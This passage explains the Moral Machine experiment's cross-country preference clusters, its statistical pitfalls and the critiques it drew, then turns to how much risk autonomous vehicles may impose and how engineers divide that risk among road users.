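Merging two single countries that are 2 units apart therefore adds 2. Merging two clusters of 20 countries whose centres are 1 unit apart adds 10, so the method delays joining large clusters. The mergers continue until all the countries are in one cluster, and their order forms a tree. Cutting the tree near the top gives the three country clusters.

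This procedure would also divide 130 random points into three groups, so finding three clusters proves very little. Awad and colleagues tested the result by cutting the tree into nine groups and comparing them with the nine cultural regions of the Inglehart–Welzel map, which other researchers had drawn from surveys of people's values. They paired each group with one region so that as many countries as possible matched, and about 54% did. That was far more than in any of 1,000 random groupings, but almost half the countries still fell outside the group paired with their region.

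### The three clusters

The Western cluster contains North America and many Protestant, Catholic and Orthodox countries in Europe. The Scandinavian and Commonwealth countries each form a branch within it. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin American countries, France, its overseas territories and some countries it once ruled.

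The group names are only a rough guide. In the nine-group version, Brazil is grouped with Poland, Russia and Ukraine, Vietnam with Britain and the United States, and the Philippines with Mexico and Chile. A company should look up the country it is entering rather than rely on the continent.

Compared with the other clusters:

- Eastern countries have a much weaker preference for the young and for people of high status.
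- Southern countries have a much stronger preference for the young, for people of high status, for women and for the fit, and a much weaker preference for humans over pets.
- Western countries have a stronger preference for staying on course.

The clusters hardly differ in their moderate preference for sparing pedestrians who cross legally, or in their weak preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers. The same clusters appeared when the team used only answers from people who had not opened the written descriptions, so translation probably did not create them.

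### Relative strength and direction

Standardised scores are easy to misread. Visitors from all 130 countries favoured sparing the young over the old, though those from China and Japan did so less strongly than most. Mind Matters (2018), an online magazine about artificial intelligence, wrongly reported that Chinese and Japanese visitors tended to save older people at the expense of younger ones.

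As a made-up example, suppose the country figures for age have a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.05. A country with an AMCE of 0.42 gets a standardised score of −1.6, and a country with 0.58 gets +1.6. Visitors from the first country spare the younger group in 71% of dilemmas and visitors from the second in 79%, yet the two countries look like opposites on a chart of standardised scores.

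Standardising also gives all nine preferences equal weight in the clustering. Country figures for staying on course span only about 0.09, whereas those for humans over pets span about 0.4. After standardisation, a typical difference between countries counts equally for both preferences, although the difference in staying on course would change far fewer decisions.

If a company programmed its cars to follow each country's majority choice on each feature separately, the first six rows of the table would produce the same rule in every country, because even the lowest figures are above zero. Only the preferences concerning women, passengers and swerving come close enough to zero for the majority choice to differ between countries.

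Relative strength does matter when two preferences conflict. If a car must spare either one child or two elderly people, a public that cares more about numbers than age may choose differently from one that cares more about age. The nine averages cannot show which choice each public would make, because each average describes a single feature across many kinds of scenarios. A researcher would have to look at answers to dilemmas in which sparing the younger side means sparing fewer people.

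Figures for the countries with the fewest respondents are also imprecise. If 101 people each played one session, they answered about 200 age dilemmas between them, and the margin of error on the AMCE would be about 0.12 either way. That is wide enough to move a country from the middle of the range to either end.

### Correlations with national characteristics

Awad and colleagues next compared the countries' preferences with measures of their culture, wealth and institutions. They used Spearman's rank correlation (ρ), which is 1 when two measures rank countries in the same order and 0 when the rankings are unrelated.

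| National measure | Goes with a stronger preference for | ρ | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | More lives over fewer | 0.50 | 87 |
| Individualism | Younger over older | 0.43 | 87 |
| Income inequality | Higher over lower status | 0.41 | 98 |
| Income per person | Lawful over unlawful pedestrians | 0.34 | 110 |
| Rule of law | Lawful over unlawful pedestrians | 0.30 | 122 |
| Women's health and survival relative to men's | Women over men | 0.29 | 104 |

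"The Moral Machine experiment" also measured how much each country's nine preferences differed from those of the United States. Countries that were culturally more distant from the United States, based on their answers to the World Values Survey, tended to have preferences that differed more (ρ = 0.49, across 72 countries).

None of these correlations is likely to be due to chance, but they are too weak to predict what one country will prefer. If the measures have roughly bell-shaped distributions, a correlation of 0.30 means that in about 60% of randomly chosen pairs of countries, the one with the stronger rule of law also has the stronger preference for sparing lawful pedestrians. For individualism and saving more lives, the figure is about 67%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The effects are also modest. For example, a rise of one standard deviation in the rule of law goes with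 a rise of 3.4 percentage points in sparing lawful pedestrians.

The paper offers a plausible explanation for each correlation. People in countries with weak institutions see rules broken more often and with less punishment, so they may be more forgiving of someone who crosses on red. People in collectivist cultures are expected to respect their elders, which would weaken the preference for sparing the young. But the authors stated that they were not trying to establish causes, and they gave three possible explanations for the inequality correlation. Living among great inequality may affect people's moral preferences. A society's general attitude to equality may shape both its income distribution and its answers. Or the website may have reached more well-off people in unequal countries, in which case the correlation reflects who answered and is not evidence of how inequality affects people.

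Wealth, strong legal institutions and individualism tend to occur together, so a correlation with one may be due to another. Awad and colleagues ran regressions with several of these measures at once and reported that their main relationships remained. But regression can adjust only for what researchers have measured, and some of the measures are crude. The individualism scores, for example, come largely from surveys of IBM employees.

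Related countries are not independent evidence. The Moral Machine team found that populations with more recent common ancestry gave more similar answers, and suggested that such societies inherit norms and borrow them from one another. If twenty Latin American countries share a preference because they share a history, they provide far fewer than twenty separate tests of a theory about inequality. The standard calculation therefore understates the uncertainty.

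Finally, a correlation between countries may not hold between people. Respondents in more unequal countries had a stronger preference for sparing high-status characters, but it does not follow that the richest people in those countries hold it most strongly, or that a person who moves to a more equal country will lose it.

### What the authors concluded

Awad and colleagues proposed the three strongest preferences, for humans, for more lives and for the young, as building blocks for a discussion of universal machine ethics, but did not claim that governments should adopt them. They observed that sparing the young would conflict with the German ethics commission's 2017 rule against distinguishing people by age, and that a government taking the German position should be ready to explain itself when a car kills a child. They advised that manufacturers and policymakers should be, "if not responsive,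 at least cognizant" of national differences, because people will not buy cars, or tolerate them on the road, if they find the ethical rules unpalatable.

That last step goes beyond their data. The experiment measured which outcome people clicked on. It did not test whether they would refuse to buy a self-driving car or object to one on their street. It is unknown whether a Southern preference for sparing the fit would affect people's use of driverless taxis.

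Awad and Dsouza wrote that they were not recommending the data for training real vehicles. The team also states in the paper's supplement that it does not endorse valuing some people above others.

They also warned policymakers against treating the results as conclusive evidence of what societies want, because the visitors were self-selected. PBS's *In a crash, should self-driving cars save passengers or pedestrians* noted that the map of participants had huge gaps in Africa, South America, Asia and the Middle East. The team argued that the visitors probably resembled the young, technically minded people who would be the first to use driverless cars. That argument is reasonable for passengers but much weaker for the pedestrians the cars will meet. As a partial check, the team reweighted its American answers to match the census on age, sex, income and education, and only the small preference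 for pedestrians over passengers changed noticeably. The team did not repeat this check for the other 129 countries.

"The Moral Machine experiment" also lists certainty as a limitation. In every dilemma, it is certain who is in front of the car and who will die. A real car might detect only a blurred shape that is probably a child, and have to choose between two manoeuvres that each carry some chance of a broken leg.

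Visitors also could not tell the car to ignore a feature, which Bigman and Gray (2020) criticised in *Life and death decisions*. After their session, however, visitors could use sliders to adjust the importance of each feature, and the team published those results in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020). Social status was the only one of the nine preferences for which the sliders and the dilemmas clearly differed. As a group, the people who had tended to save executives over homeless people in the dilemmas most often set the slider to treat them equally. A car programmed with the status preference from the dilemmas would therefore act in a way that many of these people had said they did not want.

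## How far the Moral Machine's country differences can be trusted

A company preparing its cars for Japan or Mexico can look up that country's nine preferences in the Moral Machine's public data. Critics have objected to the sample, the lack of an option to treat people equally and the artificial crashes. Some country figures also come from very few people. Some of these problems affect the worldwide results just as much, but others matter mainly when comparing two countries.

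### Who visited the site

Awad and colleagues' main check on self-selection in the Moral Machine was to reweight the American answers, which noticeably changed only one small preference. They sorted the American respondents into 300 demographic groups, 20 of which had no respondents. Those 20 groups held less than 4% of the population.

The result suggests that the excess of young men in the American sample did little to distort the findings. It doesn't account for differences between visitors and non-visitors of the same age, sex, income and education. A retired woman who plays an online game about self-driving cars may not think like her neighbours, and the researchers themselves said it was a strong assumption that she does.

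Self-selection distorts a comparison between countries only if it works differently in each. Differences in the traits the Moral Machine measured probably can't create large gaps. In its regressions, being male lowered the chance of sparing female characters by about six percentage points. If 90% of one country's visitors were men and 60% of another's were, the resulting gap would be only about two percentage points. Unmeasured traits could matter more, especially in countries where few people are online.

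Visitors on phones saw one outcome at a time, with smaller characters, and their answers differed slightly from those of visitors on computers. A country where most people used phones could therefore look a little different from others for that reason alone.

Awad and colleagues replied that their country figures fit other research on culture, since countries culturally closer to the United States gave answers more like those of Americans. Random error would not produce that pattern, but sampling bias could, because the kind of person who finds such a website varies with a country's wealth and culture. This objection therefore makes the exact ranking of countries doubtful, though it casts little doubt on the worldwide direction of the main preferences.

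### An option to treat people equally

In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) tested how people answer when they can decline to favour some lives over others, an option the Moral Machine did not offer. They recruited about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain, with quotas for age, sex and ethnicity, and excluded 647 who failed attention checks. Of the rest, 1,129 had to say which of two groups a self-driving car should be programmed to kill, while the other 1,223 could also choose to treat the lives of both groups equally.

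When people had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% saved the women. When they could also choose to treat the two equally, 97.9% did. Equal treatment was the most popular answer to seven of the eight questions, all except whether to save more people or fewer.

Awad and colleagues replied that the wording favoured the third option, because the first two contained the word "kill" and the third did not. They pointed out that the third could also be worded as "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", which would sound much less attractive.

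Bigman and Gray had partly anticipated this. In a second study, they told 843 Americans that under the third option, equal treatment, the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for this option fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions, and 53.1% now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law over people who broke it. But large majorities still wanted the car to ignore gender, fitness and status. In a third study, 89.9% of 993 Americans preferred a car that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of people, to one that also considered age, gender and status.

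The Moral Machine team's other reply used the sliders that visitors could adjust after answering the dilemmas. The middle of each slider meant equal treatment, and 585,531 people moved at least one slider. The middle was the most common position for gender, fitness, social status, pedestrians versus passengers and staying on course, but not for sparing humans, more lives, the young or lawful pedestrians. The slider and survey results therefore match on gender, fitness and status but differ on age.

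The sliders were themselves biased because each began at a position estimated from the visitor's earlier choices. Someone who had just spared the young in two dilemmas, for example, found the age slider already tilted towards the young. The team also looked only at people who had moved each slider, but a person can move a slider and still leave it near its starting position.

A car told to "treat them equally" also needs a rule for deciding who dies. In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) separated the wish to ignore personal features from the choice of that rule. The car could stay on course, choose at random or alternate between the two kinds of victim. These rules can lead to very different results. Suppose a car will hit a mother and her child unless it swerves, and each possible swerve kills one of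 them. A car that ignores age and always stays on course kills both, while one that first saves as many lives as possible and then chooses at random kills one.

They offered 102 people these rules in place of the vague third option. People chose the impartial option in 76% of cases when the rule was to stay on course, 67% when it was random choice and 61% when it was alternation. The feature at stake mattered even more:

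| Feature | Ignore it: Bigman and Gray's second study | Ignore it: Paulo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 92.6% | 89.5% |
| Social status | 84.7% | 73.5% |
| Age | 61.1% | 41.2% |

The last column is based on 102 people, so its figures could be off by up to ten percentage points. Even so, the order is the same in both columns, and opinion is most divided on age. In Bigman and Gray's first study, which used the more attractive wording, 77.3% wanted young and old treated equally.

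Bigman and Gray were right that the Moral Machine's figures for gender, fitness and status show how people choose whom to spare when they have to, and that most people would prefer the car to ignore these features. For age, people's preference depends on how researchers ask the question. Bigman and Gray surveyed only Americans and Britons, so we can't tell whether the wish for equal treatment is as common in Mexico or Japan. The Southern cluster's stronger preference for sparing women may mean only that the site's visitors from those countries choose more consistently when they have to.

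### Certain deaths and failed brakes

Many philosophers doubt that cars will face the Moral Machine's choice between victims, and *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel, 2024) reviews their arguments. Davnall argues that, because of how cars handle, emergency braking is always the best response to an unavoidable crash, so the car never has a reason to compare victims. Himmelreich argues that a car in an unavoidable crash is unlikely to still be able to make a controlled swerve.

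The Moral Machine avoids the first argument by specifying that the brakes have failed. "The Moral Machine Experiment" also argues that society needs to agree on rules for these cases beforehand, however rare they are. That is reasonable, but the agreed rule could be to brake as hard as possible and stay in lane. A company could use that rule in every country without consulting the nine preferences. Davnall's "always" is probably too strong, since a car may sometimes be able to brake and steer at once, but the argument removes most of the cases in which national preferences could matter.

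The certainty of the outcomes is a more serious problem. The Conversation's *What do we want driverless cars to do in unavoidable fatal crashes?* gives the example of a car that must choose between a 10% chance of killing a child and a 50% chance of killing a pensioner. Suppose a person considers the child's death $v$ times as bad as the pensioner's. That person should want the car to put the pensioner at risk only if

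$0.10\,v > 0.50$, that is, if $v > 5$.

Someone with $v = 1.1$ and someone with $v = 10$ both save the child in the Moral Machine, but they disagree here. The AMCE measures how often people favour the child, not how much more the child's death matters to them, so an engineer can't turn a country's AMCE into a weight for trading one risk against another. The next section covers later experiments with uncertain outcomes.

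LSE's *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf* (2021) criticises the assumption that a machine faces the same kind of question as a single driver. A company chooses a setting for every car in its fleet, and people may judge that policy differently from one driver's decision to swerve. Bigman and Gray's questions about how to program cars resemble the company's decision more closely than the Moral Machine's drawings do.

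### Repeating the experiment

The two-option half of Bigman and Gray's first study is also a replication of the Moral Machine with better samples. Its results matched the Moral Machine's worldwide effects in direction but not always in size, although Bigman and Gray reported a close match. They found that 87.7% would save women over men, whereas Moral Machine visitors spared the female group in about 56% of gender dilemmas.

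The likely reason is that Bigman and Gray asked about gender alone. In the Moral Machine, the same dilemma might also involve a red signal, a swerve or a passenger, and visitors could base their choice on those instead. A percentage therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the method that produced it. If a national survey found that 85% of Koreans would save women, that result would not be comparable with the Moral Machine's figure for Brazil.

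The replication also covers only two countries, both from the Western cluster, so it can't confirm the differences between clusters. The original team repeated the grouping with three other methods, measured how compact and well separated the groups were, and called the pattern fairly robust. But all these tests used the same figures for 130 countries, so they would not have revealed a bias in who visited the site.

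The public data would allow a stricter test of whether chance shaped the clusters. An analyst could split each country's visitors into two random halves, cluster the countries separately using each half, and count how many countries change cluster. A company that plans to rely on a country's cluster should run this test first.

### Trolley problems in 42 countries

The Moral Machine website also offered an older kind of dilemma, the trolley problem, in which a runaway rail vehicle will kill five people unless somebody sacrifices one. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) analysed the answers of 70,000 visitors in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*. They included only countries where at least 200 people had answered all three versions:

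- Switch: a man can divert the vehicle onto a side track, where it will kill one person. On average across countries, 81% of people approved.
- Loop: the side track leads back to the five, and the vehicle stops only because it hits the one person. 72% approved.
- Footbridge: the man can push a large person off a bridge into the vehicle's path. 51% approved.

People in all 42 countries approved of sacrificing one person most often in Switch, then Loop, then Footbridge. The level of approval varied between countries, and Americans were much more willing than people in China or Japan to make the sacrifice.

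The United States is among the most willing Western countries, while China and Japan are among the least willing Eastern ones, so studies that compare only these countries exaggerate the gap between West and East. The same caution applies to any claim about cars that rests on one American and one Japanese sample.

Better samples support part of this result. Awad and colleagues cite a survey by Ahlenius and Tännsjö (2012), which used random samples of about 1,000 people each in the United States, Russia and China. The Chinese respondents were less willing than the Americans and Russians to sacrifice one person to save five in all three versions of the trolley problem. A smaller study had found Russians less willing than English speakers, but the larger survey did not confirm this.

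In the 42-country data, sample size also helps separate real differences between countries from noise. The gap between Switch and Loop differed widely among countries with small samples, but became more alike as samples grew, which suggests that people in different countries see this distinction similarly. The gap between Loop and Footbridge, however, varied more among countries with large samples, so culture probably does affect how people feel about pushing someone off a bridge.

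Many Labs 2, an earlier project in 19 countries, shows how small samples can mislead. In 11 countries, people clearly preferred Switch to Loop, and the median sample was 149 people per version. In six countries, the preference was in the same direction but not statistically significant, and the median was 59. In the other two, the preference was reversed but also not significant, and the median was 39. Someone who looked only at those two countries might have concluded that their cultures were exceptional.

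Awad and colleagues then examined whether relational mobility, meaning how easily people in a society can form new relationships and leave old ones, could explain the differences in approval. In 23 countries with data, approval of sacrifice was higher where relational mobility was higher. The correlations were 0.67 for Switch, 0.56 for Loop and 0.64 for Footbridge, and the link remained after the team adjusted for individualism, national income and religiosity.

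The researchers' explanation is based on experiments in which people trusted someone less if that person approved of sacrificing one person to save many. Losing trust does more harm where friends are hard to replace, so people there may avoid expressing such an opinion or even holding it. This is plausible, but the experiments took place in Western societies with high relational mobility, where people can change friends easily, so the explanation is untested in societies where they can't. The researchers also acknowledged that the effect could have gone the other way, because people who can easily change friends might compete harder to seem trustworthy.

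The correlations are also less precise than they look. The true value for Switch could plausibly lie between 0.36 and 0.85. Asian countries account for most of the pattern, with a correlation of 0.95 for Switch, but the published margins imply that the study included only about six of them. Of the roughly 20,000 participants who gave personal details, three-quarters were men and three-quarters were under 32. In a statement from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, co-author Iyad Rahwan said it was too early to draw a clear causal link.

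The study suggests that people in different countries may rank cases in the same order but disagree about how acceptable each one is. The results don't give car designers a specific setting to use, because participants judged the actions of a man beside a railway rather than those of a machine.

### Sampling error in small countries

In the Moral Machine's smallest national sample, 101 people answered about 200 age dilemmas, two each, if everyone played one session. Suppose they spared the younger group as often as visitors did worldwide, with probability $p = 0.745$. Since the AMCE is $2p - 1$, its standard error is

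$2\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 2\sqrt{\dfrac{0.745 \times 0.255}{200}} \approx 0.06$

Doubling this gives the margin of error of 0.12 mentioned earlier. If two countries both have samples this small, the margin of error on the difference between them is about 0.17, nearly as wide as the range containing most national figures for age.

Even this estimate is slightly optimistic, because it is only right if each person's two answers are independent. Someone who spares the younger group once will probably do so again. If the correlation between the two answers is 0.3, the standard error rises to about 0.07.

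Larger samples solve this problem. About 3,800 people playing one session each would bring the margin down to 0.02. Sampling error therefore can't explain a sizeable difference between two countries with tens of thousands of visitors each, though self-selection still might.

An analyst can correct for small samples by moving their figures towards the average. Suppose the true national figures have a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.04, and a country with 101 visitors scores 0.60. The share of its distance from the mean to keep is

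$\dfrac{0.04^2}{0.04^2 + 0.062^2} \approx 0.30$

The best estimate for that country is then about 0.53. If the same 0.60 had come from 5,000 people, the estimate would stay close to 0.60. The published clustering made no such correction and gave a country with 101 respondents as much influence as one with 448,125.

The highest scores for sparing the young seem more likely to reflect small samples than unusually strong preferences. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (Ng and Kasneci, 2026) reports that Guernsey has the highest AMCE for sparing the young, at 0.642, followed by Réunion at 0.598, and both are small territories.

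### What Japan's score of zero means

The Moral Machine's public website does not show AMCEs. It rescales each country's figure $x$ so that the country with the weakest preference gets 0 and the one with the strongest gets 1:

$\text{score} = \dfrac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}$

Japan's score for sparing more lives is 0.00, but Japanese visitors still spared the larger group in about 69% of the dilemmas that set more lives against fewer. Ng and Kasneci traced the score back to the original data and found an average marginal component effect (AMCE) of 0.374, which gives a share of $(1 + 0.374)/2$.

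Other scores can be converted in the same way. The highest national figure for this preference is about 0.6, so the American score of 0.68 corresponds to roughly

$0.374 + 0.68 \times (0.6 - 0.374) \approx 0.53$

| Country | Website score for sparing more lives | Approximate AMCE | Larger group spared |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.68 | 0.53 | 76% |
| Mexico | 0.53 | 0.49 | 75% |
| China | 0.21 | 0.42 | 71% |
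| Japan | 0.00 | 0.37 | 69% |

The United States and Japan look far apart on the website, but their visitors differed in only about eight of every 100 dilemmas.

Rescaling also makes every country's score depend on the two most extreme countries, which may have small samples. The website ranks 117 of the 130 countries but doesn't list the other 13, which Ng and Kasneci inferred include Guernsey and Réunion. Adding those two would lower Mexico's score for sparing the young from 0.68 to about 0.56, even with Mexicans' answers unchanged. A score of 0.50 is the midpoint between the two extremes. Ng and Kasneci describe it as the median, but a typical country could score higher or lower.

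Researchers have begun to apply these scores to other machines. Ng and Kasneci asked four language models to decide whom a care, teaching or service robot should help first, then checked whether the answers varied between countries as the Moral Machine scores do. They compared only the ranking of four countries, a cautious use of the data, but acknowledged that they could not verify whether preferences about killing carry over to decisions about helping.

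### Checking a claim about a country

Anyone who reads that "people in country X want the car to spare Y" should ask:

- How many people in that country answered, and how did they come to take part? With a few hundred Moral Machine visitors, small differences from other countries mean nothing.
- Could they choose to treat everyone equally? If not, the result may show only how they break a tie.
- What does the number measure? An AMCE, a standardised score and a score from 0 to 1 are easy to confuse. Convert it into choices out of 100 before comparing countries.
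- Do the countries differ in direction, or only in strength? "Less inclined to spare the young than Americans" does not mean "inclined to spare the old".
- Which countries is the claim comparing? One country should not stand for a whole region.
- Did people judge certain deaths or risks? Answers about certain deaths do not show how much extra risk people would accept for one person in order to protect another.
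- Has anyone found the same thing in that country with a different question and a better sample? Until somebody has, treat the claim as a reason to run a local study and not as a reason to change the car.

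## Deciding how much risk is acceptable, and who bears it

Each time an autonomous vehicle overtakes a cyclist or pulls out of a side street, it takes a small chance of hurting someone. It makes such manoeuvres all day, but it almost never has to choose whom to kill. A company has to decide how much risk its cars may create in total, and how they should divide it among passengers, cyclists, pedestrians and other drivers.

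### How safe is safe enough

In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer acceptable risk from the risks people already run. He compared the death rates of activities such as skiing and flying with their benefits, and concluded that people accept roughly a thousand times more risk from activities they choose than from those imposed on them. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Paul Slovic objected that people may put up with a risk without finding it acceptable, and in 1978 they and their colleagues published a survey that asked people directly how acceptable they found various risks.

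Slovic's later work grouped the features that make a risk feel large under two headings, dread and the unknown. Khan (2022) applied them to driverless cars in *A Multiple-Case Study Exploring Risk Perceptions and Social Acceptability of Autonomous Vehicles*. People dread a danger when they can't control it, didn't choose it and expect it to be fatal. They also fear dangers that are new, hard to observe or slow to show their effects. A driverless car is likely to provoke both fears, because the passenger can't take over and few people know how the software fails. If Starr was right, cyclists beside the car should demand more safety than its passengers, because the passengers chose to get in.

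People set strict limits when surveyed about specific levels of risk. In 2019 Liu, Yang and Xu reported a survey of 499 people in China, who said whether they would accept various rates of traffic deaths from either self-driving or human-driven cars. Self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven cars to be equally accepted. Half the respondents wanted a risk about a hundred times lower than today's.

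Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan found in 2021, in three studies with 4,566 participants, that people were unwilling to adopt self-driving cars unless the cars were extremely safe. Part of the reason is that people generally distrust algorithms, and trust a self-driving car less than a conventional one with the same safety record. Another part is that most drivers think they are better than average. A driver who believes she is twice as safe as the average would see a car that matches the average as a step down.

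A demand for "five times safer" can also mean two things. One person may want a fifth of the risk that human drivers create. Another may have a fixed level in mind, say one death per billion kilometres, and work out the multiple from there. The second person would ask for a smaller multiple in a country with safer roads, without being any more tolerant of risk. If a survey asks only for the multiple, researchers can't tell which meaning a respondent had in mind, so a difference between two countries' answers may reflect their roads as much as their attitudes.

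### Comparing Japan and Israel

*Risk Perceptions and Public Acceptance of Autonomous Vehicles* (Khan, Fujiwara and colleagues, 2022) provides the most direct comparison of acceptable risk in two countries. It uses web surveys of 1,442 people in Japan and 781 in Israel. Everyone watched a short animated film about autonomous vehicles. Some versions also showed one way the vehicle could fail: a system error, a hacker taking control, or an unexpected event it could not handle.

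Respondents rated the risk of autonomous cars and buses, and of familiar dangers such as smoking, skiing, railways and nuclear power. They gave the least risky item a 10 and scored the others in proportion, so a 12 meant 20% riskier. They also rated features such as dread, control and how well people understand the danger, and said whether each item's present risk was acceptable. Wanting an item to be five times safer gave a factor of 5, being content with its present risk gave a factor of 1, and accepting double the risk gave a factor of 0.5.

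The Japanese respondents were more averse to risk than the Israelis and wanted more assurance of safety before they would accept the vehicles. Khan and her colleagues had expected this and attributed it to culture.

The evidence for a national difference is weak. All the Japanese respondents lived in Hiroshima and answered in March 2017, while the Israelis answered in 2021. Khan also surveyed 1,035 people in Hiroshima in March 2020, after two well-publicised demonstrations of autonomous vehicles there, and found that perceived risk had fallen significantly, especially dread and unfamiliarity. If three years could change opinion that much in one city, some of the gap between Japan in 2017 and Israel in 2021 may come from the difference in survey dates. The 2020 sample would have been a fairer comparison with the Israeli one.

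Another problem is that the factor measures how much safer people want the vehicle to be than they *think* it is. Suppose one person believes that autonomous cars cause 20 deaths per billion kilometres and wants them five times safer, while another believes they cause 4 and is satisfied. Both would accept 4 deaths, but their factors are 5 and 1. The Japanese respondents may have had stricter standards, or they may have believed the cars were less safe. A company could change that belief with demonstrations and data, but it would need a safer car to meet a stricter standard.

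Other surveys do not settle the matter. In the Hi-Drive survey, Japanese drivers were the second most willing of eight nationalities to use a car that drives itself under some conditions, which does not suggest that they are unusually afraid of the technology. *Understanding acceptance of autonomous vehicles in Japan, UK, and Germany* analysed surveys of 3,000 people and found more acceptance among those who saw less risk, but also among those who knew less about the vehicles. These surveys also ran at different times: January 2017 in Japan, March 2018 in Britain and late 2018 in Germany. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, so the German survey followed a death that the Japanese respondents could not have known about.

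Khan's results are more useful for planning a launch than for setting a national safety target. She suggests that telling people about system errors and hacking could make the technology more familiar but also increase their dread of it. Letting them watch or ride in a working vehicle is more promising. After a trial of autonomous buses in Hiroshima, more than 70% of residents said they intended to use them, and people who had taken a test ride expected fewer accidents. The surveys had no comparison group elsewhere in Japan, so other events between 2017 and 2020 may also have changed opinion in the city.

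### The same car in two countries

Even if people everywhere wanted self-driving cars to be safer than human drivers, the death rate those cars had to beat would differ from country to country. In 2023 road crashes killed 40,901 people in the United States and 1,624 in Great Britain, according to the two governments' statistics. Per billion kilometres driven, that is about 7.8 deaths in the United States and 3.0 in Great Britain.

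Suppose an autonomous vehicle causes 5 deaths per billion kilometres wherever it drives, and replaces human drivers for 10 billion kilometres in each country.

| | United States | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths with human drivers | 78 | 30 |
| Deaths with the autonomous vehicle | 50 | 50 |
| Difference | 28 fewer (36%) | 20 more (67%) |

A rule that autonomous cars must be safer than the average driver would allow this car in the United States and ban it in Britain. If each country instead required a car to be four times as safe as its human drivers, the limit would be about 1.95 deaths in the United States and 0.75 in Britain. A car with a rate of 1.5 would be allowed in the United States but banned in Britain, even though it would halve the British death rate.

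The rule allows a car to be more dangerous where people already face more danger. The World Health Organization estimates that road deaths per head in Africa are nearly three times those in Europe, so a company could meet the rule in many African countries with a car that European regulators would reject. If the alternative is the existing traffic, rejecting that car would increase road deaths in Africa but reduce them in Europe, so the weaker standard does not necessarily mean valuing African lives less, even though it looks that way. The case for the weaker standard fails once the company has a safer version that it could supply at little extra cost.

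The example also assumes that the car's death rate is the same in every country, but that rate, like the rate for human drivers, depends on speed limits, street layout, the number of motorcycles and how quickly ambulances arrive. Slower British streets would probably make the car safer too, but it would gain nothing from Britons' lower rate of drunk driving, because software drives it. A company therefore can't just compare its American death rate with the rate for British drivers. It has to estimate how much of the difference between countries comes from the roads and how much from the drivers.

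"Average driver" is also a lenient standard. Roughly 30% of American road deaths involve a drunk driver. Excluding those deaths, but almost none of the distance driven, would lower the American rate from 7.8 to about 5.5. A car with a rate of 6 would be safer than the average American driver but more dangerous than the average sober one. Britain's law avoids this by using careful and competent drivers as the standard. United Nations and European Union rules instead require the absence of "unreasonable" risk, as *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) explains.

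Stricter limits also take longer to prove. If a car's true death rate is $r$ per kilometre, the chance of driving $D$ kilometres without a death is about $e^{-rD}$. To be 95% confident that the rate is below $r$, a company with no deaths so far needs

$e^{-rD} \le 0.05$, which gives $D \ge 3/r$.

To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than the American average of 7.8 per billion kilometres, self-driving cars must drive about 385 million kilometres without a death. The distance is a billion kilometres for the British average, and 4 billion to show that the cars are four times as safe as British drivers. Any death increases the distance needed. Companies therefore rely at first on injuries and lesser crashes, which happen often enough to compare rates sooner.

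An autonomous car can be safer than human drivers on average while making some people less safe. The safety engineer Philip Koopman and the lawyer William Widen argue that an acceptably safe vehicle must both reduce net risk and limit any transfer of risk onto vulnerable groups. Suppose a city's human drivers kill 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians a year, and autonomous vehicles would kill 50 occupants and 30 pedestrians. Total deaths would fall from 100 to 80, but pedestrians, who gain nothing from the rides, would die 50% more often.

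### Dividing risk between road users

Engineers can handle these trade-offs by giving every possible harm a number. Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, defines risk as the probability of an unwanted event multiplied by its severity. For a driving manoeuvre that might harm several people,

$\text{expected harm} = \sum_i p_i \, s_i$

where $p_i$ is the probability of harm to person $i$ and $s_i$ is how bad that harm would be.

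Goodall takes an example from a Google patent, in which a car is stuck behind a truck that hides the traffic light. Moving to the left lane would give a better view but carries risks. The patent gives hitting a pedestrian a severity of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001%, which multiply to a penalty of 1. Being hit from behind is less severe, at 10,000, but its probability of 0.03% gives it a higher penalty of 3. The penalties total 8, unless the car needs to turn right at the lights, in which case the inconvenience adds another 50. The figures are only illustrative, but a company could adjust such figures to reflect a country's preferences, for example by raising the 100,000 if it decided that pedestrians deserved more protection.

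The same calculation applies to a car's position in its lane. Suppose an autonomous vehicle is driving between two cars, with five people in the one on the left and one person in the one on the right. Every collision kills everyone in both vehicles involved. Driving in the middle minimises the chance of a collision, and moving to the right gives the five people more room. With made-up probabilities, a million such journeys might produce:

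| Per million journeys | In the middle | Further right |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions with the car carrying five | 1 | 0.5 |
| Collisions with the car carrying one | 1 | 2 |
| All collisions | 2 | 2.5 |
| Deaths if the autonomous vehicle is empty | 6 | 4.5 |
| Deaths if it carries one passenger | 8 | 7 |

Moving right causes 25% more collisions but fewer deaths. It halves the risk to each of the five people on the left and doubles the risk to the person on the right. It also raises the autonomous vehicle passenger's chance of dying from 2 in a million to 2.5 in a million.

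An engineer who wants to avoid collisions would keep the car in the middle, while one who wants to minimise expected harm would move it to the right. The driver on the right might reasonably object to facing more danger because she is travelling alone. Goodall raises a similar objection to another patent, in which a car between a truck and a small car moves away from the truck, presumably because hitting the small car would do less damage. Over millions of miles, truck drivers would have slightly fewer crashes and drivers of small cars slightly more, without anyone having consulted them. He thinks the public might accept this if companies were open about how the software divides risk and could justify that division.

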